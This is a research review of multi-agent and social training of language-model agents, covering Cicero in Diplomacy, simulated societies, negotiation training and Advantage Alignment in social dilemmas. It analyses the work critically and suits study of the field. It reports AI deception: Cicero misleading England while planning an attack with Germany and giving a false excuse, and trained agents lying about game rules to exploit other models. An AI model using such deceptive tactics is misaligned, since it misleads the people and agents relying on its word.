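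Suppose Austria can either support Italy or attack it, and that people in this position support Italy 80% of the time. Austria's expected score is 20% if it supports Italy and 22% if it attacks. With scores written as fractions, the attack gains a factor of $e^{0.02/\lambda}$, which is 1.22 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 7.39 when $\lambda$ is 0.01:

| Action | Human model | Expected score | Policy at $\lambda=0.1$ | Policy at $\lambda=0.01$ |
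|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Italy | 80% | 0.20 | 77% | 35% |
| Attack Italy | 20% | 0.22 | 23% | 65% |

Austria behaves much as a person would under the strong penalty, but under the weak one, a gain of two percentage points is enough to make it attack most of the time.

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL against six copies of the cloned policy. With $\lambda=0.1$, it predicted the moves in 226 human games about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda=0.001$, it outperformed search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human moves. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore made the agent stronger, presumably because it could better predict the other players' moves.

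In that work, the penalty applied only when the agent was choosing a move. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also applied it during self-play training to produce an agent called Diplodocus. They drew each player's $\lambda$ at random from a range because people differ in how closely they follow habit. The reference policy stayed fixed throughout training, whereas some other recipes replace it with newer copies. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also keeps the reference policy fixed, to prevent the final policy from drifting from human conventions.

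Diplodocus models the other players with a $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it uses 0.0001 for itself. Jacob and colleagues proved that a piKL policy's divergence from the anchor is eventually at most the largest possible reward divided by $\lambda$. If the largest reward is 1, that limit is 10 nats at $\lambda=0.1$ but 10,000 at $\lambda=0.0001$, which is no restriction in practice. So Diplodocus stays close to human play mainly in its predictions of what others will do. Its own moves can be much better than a person's, as long as they are among the 30 or so candidates that its trained policy suggests.

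### The 200-game tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a machine but not which. Two agents were versions of Diplodocus, one trained with a higher range of $\lambda$ and the other with a lower range. The third, BRBot, had learned the best response to six players who acted exactly like the cloned policy, and the fourth was DORA. The ranks below are out of the 43 participants who played at least five games, and are adjusted for the strength of their opponents and their starting positions.

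| Agent | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

DORA's low score confirms that it plays poorly with real people as well as with imitations of them. The gap of 14 points between DORA and Diplodocus-High is nearly three times its standard error. The gap of 4 points between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error, so the tournament doesn't show which of them is better. Diplodocus clearly beat BRBot, by 10 points or more, in a larger set of games among agents. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot learned to exploit blunders that the clone makes and people don't. They acknowledge that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. They also report that a contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or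 so games early.

Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. The panel was small, but the experts' choice of whom to cooperate with is closer to a measure of human-aligned behaviour than the score is.

The result doesn't show how well the penalty would constrain a stronger optimiser. Diplodocus looks one turn ahead, so it is a much weaker planner than those Cohen and colleagues considered when they argued that such a penalty can fail.

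### How Cicero joined talking to planning

Full Diplomacy includes negotiation, and an agent can't learn to negotiate in English by playing against itself, because nothing in self-play would lead it to English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues solved this in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, 2022) by attaching a language model to a piKL planner, and called the combination Cicero. They trained the 2.7-billion-parameter language model on almost 13 million messages from about 40,000 online games.

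A model that only imitated those messages would sound like a player but might promise support it wasn't going to give. The researchers therefore trained their model to write messages that fit a given plan, which they called an intent. This required labelling each human message with the plan behind it. The orders the player eventually gave were a poor guide, since the player may have lied or changed their mind. So the researchers trained a second model to predict orders from conversations, using only cases where a lie detector classified the player as truthful, and used its predictions as the labels. If a player wrote "I'll support you" and then attacked, the label would still tend to be "support", so most of the training examples were honest even though the conversations contained many lies.

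During a game, Cicero works as follows:

1. A cloned policy predicts each player's orders from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. piKL adjusts the predictions according to what would benefit each player. If England promises to withdraw but would gain a lot by attacking, the planner gives the promise less weight.
3. Cicero picks the orders that do best against the predicted ones, with a small penalty for orders the cloned policy considers unlikely.
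4. These orders, together with the orders Cicero would like from the other player, become the intent for the next message.
5. The language model writes candidate messages to fit the intent.
6. Filters remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the intent, or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

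Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns, and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. Users of the website had been told that some kinds of game might include AI agents, but nobody told these players they were facing one. No in-game message indicated that any of them had noticed, though one player said afterwards that an account might be a bot.

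### How honest Cicero was

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design supports this in the narrow sense that Cicero's messages about the current turn were meant to match the orders it planned when it sent them. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a model that imitated human messages without seeing the board or a plan. In a separate test, a filter caught 65% of the remaining contradictions.

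However, Cicero could still make a promise, revise its plan after the next message from someone else, and attack without warning. Its penalty for unlikely orders was too weak to prevent this. People might attack a player they had just promised to help only a hundredth as often as they would give another order. With the published $\lambda$ of 0.003 and scores between 0 and 1, Cicero would still choose the attack if it raised the expected score by about 0.014. The last filter also removed messages that would have warned a victim. The intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so what Cicero said about next year was a guess at what a human player might plan.

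Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the published transcripts and concluded in *AI Deception* that Cicero was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than truth, so the definition applies whether or not the system has intentions. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was reassured, it told Germany that they could attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, when asked why, said it had expected Russia to betray it. After its servers went down for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

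These examples refute the stronger claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally, which Park and colleagues attribute to one of its developers. It is less clear whether they show premeditation. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero made its offer to England after the deal with Germany, so it hadn't simply switched plans after making the offer. But its planner related dialogue only to the current turn's orders, and it couldn't work out that a false alliance would help it later. The language model may just have written the kind of message that people send to England in that position. The girlfriend excuse is probably an even simpler case of imitation, since human players say such things, and for them the excuse can be true.

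Park and colleagues selected their examples and give no rate, so it is hard to say how often Cicero misled people. Later assessments don't support the original description. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games but finds that it hasn't mastered communication and persuasion, which it says would require, among other things, consistency between words and actions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe, even though its developers aimed for honesty. The paper acknowledges that its classification scheme would not have flagged the project in advance.

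Cicero also provides limited evidence about whether other agents' reactions can teach honesty. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken a huge amount of computation, so the practice games contained no messages, and no agent in them could lose an ally's trust by lying. The planner didn't account for how a broken promise would affect a relationship later in the game either. Any honesty Cicero had came from how its developers labelled the data and connected the planner to the language model.

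How much honesty the other players wanted is also debatable. Diplomacy's rules allow betrayal, players expect it, and a policy cloned from their games includes it. A penalty for departing from human play would keep betrayal at about its usual level. But the other players had not agreed to be deceived about whether they were talking to a person, and a hotel dealing with a travel assistant hasn't agreed to a game that allows betrayal. An assistant built like Cicero would tell the hotel its current plan, keep quiet about anything that weakened its bargaining position, and cancel as soon as it found a slightly better room.

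## Values taught in a simulated society of language models

Cicero's practice games contained no messages, so reactions to lies could not shape its training. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a society of language models that mostly answer questions and react to each other's answers. They argued that people learn what is acceptable partly from how others respond to them, whereas a language model trains alone on fixed text. They called their method Stable Alignment.

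### One question in the sandbox

The society, which they named the sandbox, has 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Liu and colleagues ran three such societies, one on GPT-4 and two on older OpenAI models, and gave them 9,662 sensitive questions from a dataset Anthropic had published. One of their examples is a user who asks how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught. The question goes through the loop as follows, with invented answers:

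1. Software gives the question to one agent and activates some of the others.
2. The agent searches its memory for the most similar question it has answered before. If the match is close enough, the old answer goes into its prompt to keep its opinions consistent. It then writes a draft, perhaps advising the user to wait until the manager has gone home.
3. The other agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 for how well it fits shared social values, and again for how much they would like to keep talking to its author. They also give reasons. One might give it a 2 for values because it helps a thief.
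4. The first agent revises its draft in light of the comments. The new version might refuse to help and suggest asking the employer for an advance on wages. The agent stores this version in its memory.
5. Observers, which are copies of ChatGPT without a memory, rate both the draft and the revision.

The agents' answers improve because revised answers accumulate in their memories, while their parameters never change. The simulation ends when the ratings stop rising.

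### The three stages of training

The model that Liu and colleagues wanted to improve was Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions. It never joined the society. They kept LLaMA out to avoid model collapse, in which training on generated text makes a model worse. Stable Alignment is therefore closer to imitation learning than to MARL, because the society produces off-policy data and the learner trains on them afterwards. The data consist of 169,000 examples, which the learner uses in three stages:

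| Stage | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A question | The highest-rated answer, in preference to lower-rated ones |
| Self-critique | A question with a good or bad answer | The comments that the answer received |
| Realignment | A question with a bad answer attached | A criticism of the bad answer, then a good answer |

The second stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the other two, each training batch holds four answers to the same question. If $L_i$ is the behaviour cloning loss for answer $i$ and $r_i$ is its rating, the total loss is

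$$L = L_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \ne \text{best}} \max\{L_{\text{best}} - L_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\; 0\}.$$

The first term makes the best answer more probable. The second makes each worse answer less probable until its loss exceeds the best answer's by a margin that grows with the gap between their ratings. The constant $M$ scales this margin.

Suppose $M$ is 0.1, the best answer has a rating of 7 and a loss of 1.2, and a second answer has a rating of 3 and a loss of 1.3. The margin is 0.4, so the second answer adds 0.3 to the sum. Training makes the second answer less likely until its loss reaches 1.6. An answer with a loss of 1.3 but a rating of 6 would add nothing, since its margin is only 0.1. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2. Much higher values lowered the model's alignment ratings and made its text less natural.

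### Ratings and adversarial prompts

People rated the trained models' answers to 200 test questions on a scale of 1 to 10. They also rated answers to an adversarial version of the test, which attached a bad answer to each question. TruthfulQA is a separate test of whether a model can pick out the truth among common misconceptions.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | TruthfulQA |
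|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour cloning on the sandbox's good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.31 |
| Imitation stage only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.40 |
| Imitation and self-critique | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.47 |
| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.60 |

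Training against bad examples seems to help a great deal with adversarial questions. The imitation stage, which also trains against low-rated answers, did far better on them than behaviour cloning, though the two gave similar results on ordinary ones.

The adversarial test score rose from 6.59 to 8.23 in the last stage, realignment, where the model practises on questions with a bad answer attached. The adversarial test has exactly this form, so the gain shows that the model learned to resist one kind of attack, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle attacks that look different.

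In head-to-head comparisons, people judged the model at least as good as ChatGPT 66% of the time on ordinary questions and 69% on adversarial ones. In another study, 206 Americans rated it about as harmless as ChatGPT (5.52 versus 5.69 out of 7) and more engaging (4.68 versus 4.15).

Liu and colleagues also generated data with only one agent to test how much the society contributed. Training on this data raised Alpaca's score on ordinary questions from 5.49 to 7.22, compared with 7.35 for the full society's data, so one agent produced about 93% of the gain. On prompts designed to draw out toxic text, one agent produced only about 30% of the gain. The other agents' reactions therefore seem to help with such prompts, while most of the improvement on ordinary questions comes from copying a stronger model.

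### Whose values the model learned

In the prompt for rating a draft, Liu and colleagues defined a good answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, and explained each term. The agents applied this definition as their earlier training had taught them to. The people who compared the finished models' answers were given the same definition, so their judgments show that the model meets the standard, but not that these people would have chosen it themselves.

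Agents running on the same model can also share the same errors, which averaging their ratings won't remove. Suppose every agent rates a certain kind of answer one point too high and also makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging ten ratings cuts the random error to about 0.3 points but leaves the shared error at one point.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream judgments. They suggest that representing some groups might require models trained on text from those communities. They also note that the sandbox treats social norms as fixed, although norms change.

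The researchers' model sometimes gives generic answers, and they would like it to work out why someone is asking before it refuses. For example, a shop owner might ask how staff could steal from her register so that she can prevent it. The sandbox's agents rate how the answer sounds to them, and none of them is assigned to represent her.

### One model playing everyone affected

A simulator called MATRIX can include the shop owner as a character. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) had one model play everyone an answer might affect. The model first answers the question, then invents up to four roles. One is the user, who acts on the answer step by step. The others are people nearby or objects, such as the cash register.

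The same model also plays a moderator, which rejects impossible actions, decides who would notice each action, and records any harm. In the cash register case, the user might take the money and a colleague might get the blame. After at most 12 actions, the moderator summarises what happened. The model uses the summary to criticise and revise its first answer.

This is slow, so Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the improved answers, which let it produce similar ones directly. They used about 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful requests, and started from models that had not been trained to refuse anything.

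GPT-4 judged 100 answers from each of four datasets. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way beat Stable Alignment in 73–80% of comparisons and lost in 4–13%. Its lead over RLCD, the strongest rival method, was much smaller, and on one dataset it won 44% and lost 41%. In a test with 875 ratings, human volunteers preferred the smaller 13-billion-parameter version to GPT-4. Pang and colleagues describe this result as better alignment with human values, but the test used harmful requests, so it mostly measured how well the models refuse, which is only a small part of acting as people want.

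Their comparison of training data is more informative. When they trained the model only on answers to harmful requests, it beat the original model 89.3% of the time. But when the trained model ran the simulation before answering, its win rate fell to 21.4%. Adding helpful answers to the training data raised the win rate with the simulation to 63.3%, and adding dialogue from the simulations raised it to 95.6%. A model that has learned only to refuse probably also refuses to play a thief, or plays one badly, so its simulation doesn't show what a theft would lead to.

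Pang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, MATRIX does at least as well as Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises its answers using written principles. One assumption is that all the criticisms from a simulation together work at least as well as any one of them. The theorem also requires

$$\sqrt{\xi} < 1-\sqrt{1-e^{-\lambda}},$$

where $\xi$ is the success rate of a fixed written criticism on the request it suits best. Here $\lambda$ measures how unreliable the simulated criticisms are when used one at a time. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the fixed criticism must fail more than half the time even on that request. Since some requests are easy to answer well, this condition is harder to meet than Pang and colleagues suggest, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

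Assigning roles may be enough without the simulated scenes or the fine-tuning. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that assigning roles cut DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe outputs on a benchmark of adversarial prompts from 81.4% to 3.6%.

### Rewarding agents for reaching agreement

MATRIX's characters react to an answer but don't have to reach an agreement with each other. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model through arguments between two agents with opposed views. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas for the agents to argue about, ranging from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to what to do about a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. The team also prepared 25 pairs of opposed characters, such as one who wants to cut costs and one who wants the highest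 quality.

For each dilemma, Qwen3-14B plays one character and a frozen copy of it plays the other. They talk for up to seven rounds, until GPT-4o-mini judges that they have agreed on a concrete plan. The first agent then writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they don't agree, the score is 0. The model goes through each dilemma eight times, and each attempt receives an advantage of

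$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. Training favours the dialogues with positive advantages. It leaves the wording of the final plan alone, because the aim is to improve the negotiation. This is reinforcement learning on the learner's own behaviour, which neither Stable Alignment nor MATRIX uses. There is no KL penalty.

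If seven attempts score 4 and one ends without agreement, each of the seven gets an advantage of about +0.4 and the failed attempt gets −2.6. The training therefore strongly discourages holding out. That suits two colleagues who both have a reasonable point, but a travel assistant should sometimes walk away from a hotel's offer. An agent could never gain by walking away in these dialogues.

During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared how well different models' final plans resolved the conflicts. With normal random sampling, the negotiating model beat the original in 63% of the comparisons that had a winner, and beat a model trained alone towards the same values in 73%. The model trained alone lost to the original 58% of the time, so training on values alone had made it worse at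 handling disagreement.

Part of the negotiating model's advantage may come from practice on similar dilemmas, since the other model trained on open-ended questions. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate this effect from the effect of negotiation. They add that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. On open-ended questions, the negotiating model showed the target values less well than the model that had trained alone, winning about 40% of comparisons.

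GPT-5.2 judged all of these answers without any human judges, and one published example gives reason to doubt its judgment. In the example, a therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The negotiating model recommended persuading the client to come forward and said that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", although the client may refuse. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's, and one reason it gave was that the original model overpromised exoneration.

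The team also chose an unusual set of target values, "Collective Agency", which combines knowledge, benevolence, vitality and power. Power here means the capacity to carry out one's intentions, and many people would hesitate to reward an AI system for that, even alongside benevolence. The method would work with another scoring guide, so whoever writes the guide chooses the values, as in the sandbox.

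The negotiating model may also have learned habits that work only with copies of itself, as the Diplomacy agent DORA did. Anantaprayoon and colleagues note that self-play may limit the variety of negotiating strategies, and they didn't test the model against people or other companies' models.

### Norms in a shared fishery

In the designs described so far, a model scores or criticises each answer. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave their agents no score, to see whether a group would develop workable norms from experience. The agents fish in a shared lake without being told how their catch affects it. Each round, they decide how hard to fish, can pay to punish another agent, see how some of the others are doing, and vote on a rule for the group.

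If $R$ is the stock left after fishing, $K$ the most the lake can hold and $r$ the growth rate, the next round starts with

$$R + rR\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right).$$

Suppose $K$ is 100 and 50 fish remain. The lake gains 5 fish in the harsh setting, where $r$ is 0.2, and 15 in the rich one, where $r$ is 0.6. Ten agents could each take 0.5 fish in the harsh setting or 1.5 in the rich one without shrinking the stock. The agents must also eat, and a run ends when the stock collapses or any agent starves, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

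Gupta and colleagues first tested simple programmed agents that copy richer neighbours. Agent $i$ adopts agent $k$'s strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta(P_k-P_i)}},$$

where $P$ is wealth and $\delta$ sets how strongly wealth matters. With $\delta=1$, an agent copies a neighbour who is two units richer 88% of the time, however that neighbour got rich. The language-model agents don't follow this rule. They read about others' results in their prompts and decide for themselves what to do, and their parameters never change.

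The researchers compared seven language models, with 10 runs of up to 50 rounds for each condition. Some agents started with selfish instructions and others with altruistic ones, such as preserving the lake for future generations. In the rich setting, groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often lasted nearly all 50 rounds, while those on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30, whatever their instructions. The choice of model explained about 28% of the variation in survival, and the instructions explained about 2%. In the harsh setting, altruistic instructions helped groups running on the larger models, but groups on the smaller models overfished and collapsed early with either type of instructions.

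They also removed parts of the system, using three of the models:

| What the agents could use | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither others' results nor a vote | 16.2 |
| Others' results only | 17.6 |
| A vote on a group rule only | 27.1 |

Groups that could both vote and see how others were doing lasted about 23 rounds, if 21.0 is the average for all four versions, as the published statistics suggest. Seeing how others were doing therefore added little on its own and may have weakened the effect of the vote. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitate whoever is doing well in the short term, which in a fishery can be the one who overfishes. The vote helped selfish groups most, and they lasted 38.2 rounds on average with it alone. But GPT-4o's groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with the vote alone.

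This is a reason to doubt that agents will pick up good values from each other. Agents that copy whatever succeeds may learn to take more than a fair share or, with a simulated audience, to be persuasive. An explicit rule that the group has chosen seems to be a better guide, at least in this game.

### How well simulated people match real ones

A simulated society can teach a model how people react only if its members react as people do. Liu and colleagues cited studies in which language models reproduced findings from social science experiments to support their use of simulation. But a model that matches people's average answers in an experiment may still do a poor job of imitating a customer who is impatient or doesn't know what they want.

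Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, measured the difference on Tau-Bench, the customer-service benchmark. They kept the same agent, running on GPT-5.5, and changed who played the customer:

| Customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Real people | 63.6% |
| Leading assistant models | 82.4–84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, pretrained only | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, pretrained only | 47.6% |

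An agent that fails with more than a third of real customers fails with only about a sixth of simulated ones, probably because developers train assistant models to be helpful and clear, which makes the models unusually easy customers. Models that researchers trained specifically to simulate users were closer to people, and the agent's success rates with them were at most 10.3 points away from its rate with real customers.

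Phan and colleagues built a simulator of this kind, also called MIMESIS. They first trained it to predict what users would write next in real conversations. They then trained it to write a private thought before each message, using data in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 kinds of awkward behaviour found in the data, such as changing the requirements along the way or not answering a question properly.

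Agents trained with MIMESIS as the user did better on average across eight environments than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and this was true with each of the nine other simulators used for testing. Those simulators were also models, so the result shows that the training carries over to unfamiliar simulators, but not how much it would help with people.

The private thoughts can also guide the agent's training. A coach model turns the simulated user's thoughts and next message into short notes on what the agent should have done. A copy of the agent that is given the notes then scores each token of the agent's original reply, much as the teacher does in on-policy distillation. This improved results further with all nine simulators. The agent does not see the thoughts or notes in use, so it has to learn to infer what users want from what they say.

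These experiments measure whether the agent completes a task, and a simulator that is as difficult as real customers could still be wrong about what people find acceptable. But one of the 13 behaviours comes close to the problem of values, because it involves users who judge the result by a standard they never mention, like the traveller who got the eleven-hour stopover. An assistant that practises with such users has a reason to ask about stopovers before it pays.

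## Language models trained against each other in social dilemmas

A hotel's booking agent, unlike a difficult customer, works for somebody else and may also be learning. Piche and colleagues trained language models for this kind of situation, in which each agent earns its own payoff. They first used naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, which ignores that the other agent is learning too, and the models became greedy. When they then used Advantage Alignment, most of the agents cooperated with cooperative partners and stopped when a partner took advantage of them.

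### Three games

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, repeated for 10 rounds with the same payoffs as in the flight-booking example. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Language models' training data probably includes a lot about this game, so the researchers left out its name and called the two actions A and B.

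In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both can see all the values. They state at the same time how many of each item they want. If agent 1 asks for $p_1$ of $q$ items and agent 2 asks for $p_2$, agent 1 receives

$$\frac{q\,p_1}{\max(q,\;p_1+p_2)}.$$

Each agent therefore gets what it asked for if there is enough, and a proportional share if there isn't. Suppose a hat is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob, a book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and a ball is worth 1 to both. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they share the balls equally, each gets 105 points. If both ask for everything, each gets half of everything and scores 60 points.

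The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds messages. Each agent receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The agents divide 10 coins, each worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. They have to talk to find out who values the coins more. Each sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. Software reveals the hands and the requests before the next round, so each agent finds out whether the other lied.

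The agents do best together if they tell the truth and let the winner take all the coins, since each should win about half the time. The rules imply these average points per round, with the row player's first:

| | Other agent shares honestly | Other agent asks for all the coins |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares honestly** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Asks for all the coins** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Asking for everything gains an agent only 2.5 points a round, but the other agent loses 25. Lying earns slightly more. If Bob has the losing hand but convinces Alice that he has the winning one, she asks for nothing, so he gets 10 points instead of 5 and she gets 0 instead of 50.

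### Naive training made the models greedy

Piche and colleagues used self-play to train open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In all three games, every model ended up earning about the payoff for mutual greed. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is a third of what mutual cooperation would earn. Under the rules of the other two games, it is 55% of the cooperative payoff in Trust-and-Split and about 65% in Split No-Comm, averaged over the possible item values.

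In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before their rewards collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. Training clearly eliminated the models' initial cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but its effect is less clear in the other games, where some models cooperated little to begin with.

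As in the flight-booking example, defecting earns more reward in any one round whatever the other agent does, so training makes defection more likely. Cooperating earns more over several rounds only if the other agent responds to how it was treated, and an ordinary model may not do this consistently enough for training to reinforce cooperation.

In Split No-Comm, the trained agents asked for as much as possible of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins, so a developer who checked only whether their messages were true would have found nothing wrong.

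The training objective had no KL penalty in the prisoner's dilemma and a very weak one (coefficient 0.001) in the other games. A stronger penalty might have preserved more of the models' original habits, but those habits vary widely between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 standard games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across four generations of OpenAI's models the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A developer who relied on a model's existing tendency to cooperate could therefore lose that tendency with the next upgrade.

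Piche and colleagues also used naive MARL to train an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. In Trust-and-Split, the agent learned to misstate which hand beats which so that it could claim the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false statement and the unfair split. Its written reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other agent was lying.

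The same trick worked on GPT-5 nano. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent began to exploit GPT-5 nano after roughly 150 training steps, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. GPT-5 nano was also the least cooperative model in Affonso's comparison, so low cooperation doesn't seem to protect a model from deception. The evidence is limited, since the researchers ran the GPT-5 nano experiment only once and set both OpenAI models to low reasoning effort. With more effort, the models might have detected that the claim contradicted the rules of rock-paper-scissors.

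### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

Reinforcement learning multiplies the change in an action's probability by a weight. In naive MARL, the weight is the agent's advantage (its return minus the average of comparable attempts). Advantage Alignment adds a second term. For agent 1 in round $t$, the weight is

$$w_t = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1,$$

where $A_t^1$ is agent 1's advantage in that round and $A_t^2$ is the other agent's. The discount $\gamma$ makes older rounds count for less, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. If $\beta$ is 0, this is naive MARL again.

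Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 1, and agent 1 has played two rounds. In the third round, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for the other agent. If agent 1's advantage was +1 in both earlier rounds, the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The weight is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71 = 1.04, so training makes cooperation more likely. If agent 1's advantage was −1 in both earlier rounds, the weight is −0.5 − 1.54 = −2.04, so training makes cooperation less likely.

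The table adds a greedy action with the opposite effects, +0.5 for agent 1 and −1 for the other agent:

| Action in the third round | Naive MARL | After two good rounds | After two bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.5 | +1.04 | −2.04 |
| Be greedy | +0.5 | −1.04 | +2.04 |

Naive MARL favours greed regardless of what happened before. Advantage Alignment favours cooperation when the agent has been doing well and greed when it has been doing badly. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate without being instructed to or seeing it demonstrated.

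The formula measures only how well the earlier rounds went for agent 1, not whether the other agent was responsible. The researchers partly correct for this by comparing attempts that have the same hands and item values. A lucky hand then raises the average as well as the individual return, so it doesn't count as good treatment.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived the new term from two assumptions about the other agent. It tries to maximise its own return, and it chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the return it expects. The argument then goes like this:

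1. Agent 1's return depends on what the other agent does.
2. What the other agent does depends on the returns it expects from its actions.
3. Those returns depend partly on how agent 1 responds later.
4. Agent 1 can therefore encourage an action that was good for it by responding in a way that benefits the other agent, and discourage a harmful action by responding in a way that hurts it.

The formula multiplies agent 1's past advantages by the other agent's present advantage because of step 4. The derivation is approximate because it ignores that raising the probability of one action must lower the probability of others.

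An earlier method, LOLA, works on the same principle but simulates how the other agent's parameters will change in training. Its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment only multiplies numbers that the training software has already calculated. Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update can be written in a form very similar to Advantage Alignment's.

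Piche and colleagues also proved that the new term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. That is usually desirable, but two agents that always defect are in such an equilibrium. The new term can't move them out of it, so training has to keep them from reaching it. They had the learner play an older copy of itself in about half of its games to expose it to more varied opponents. These older opponents weren't enough to produce cooperation when $\beta$ was set to 0.

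If $\beta$, the weight on the new term, is too large, an agent can raise that term by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The researchers chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

### Results with different partners

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents learned to play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other agent's previous move. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated. Against an agent that always defected, they lost only the first round. Over 10 rounds against such an agent, a tit-for-tat player gets 9 points and the defector gets 14, whereas a player who always cooperated would get 0 and the defector would get 50.

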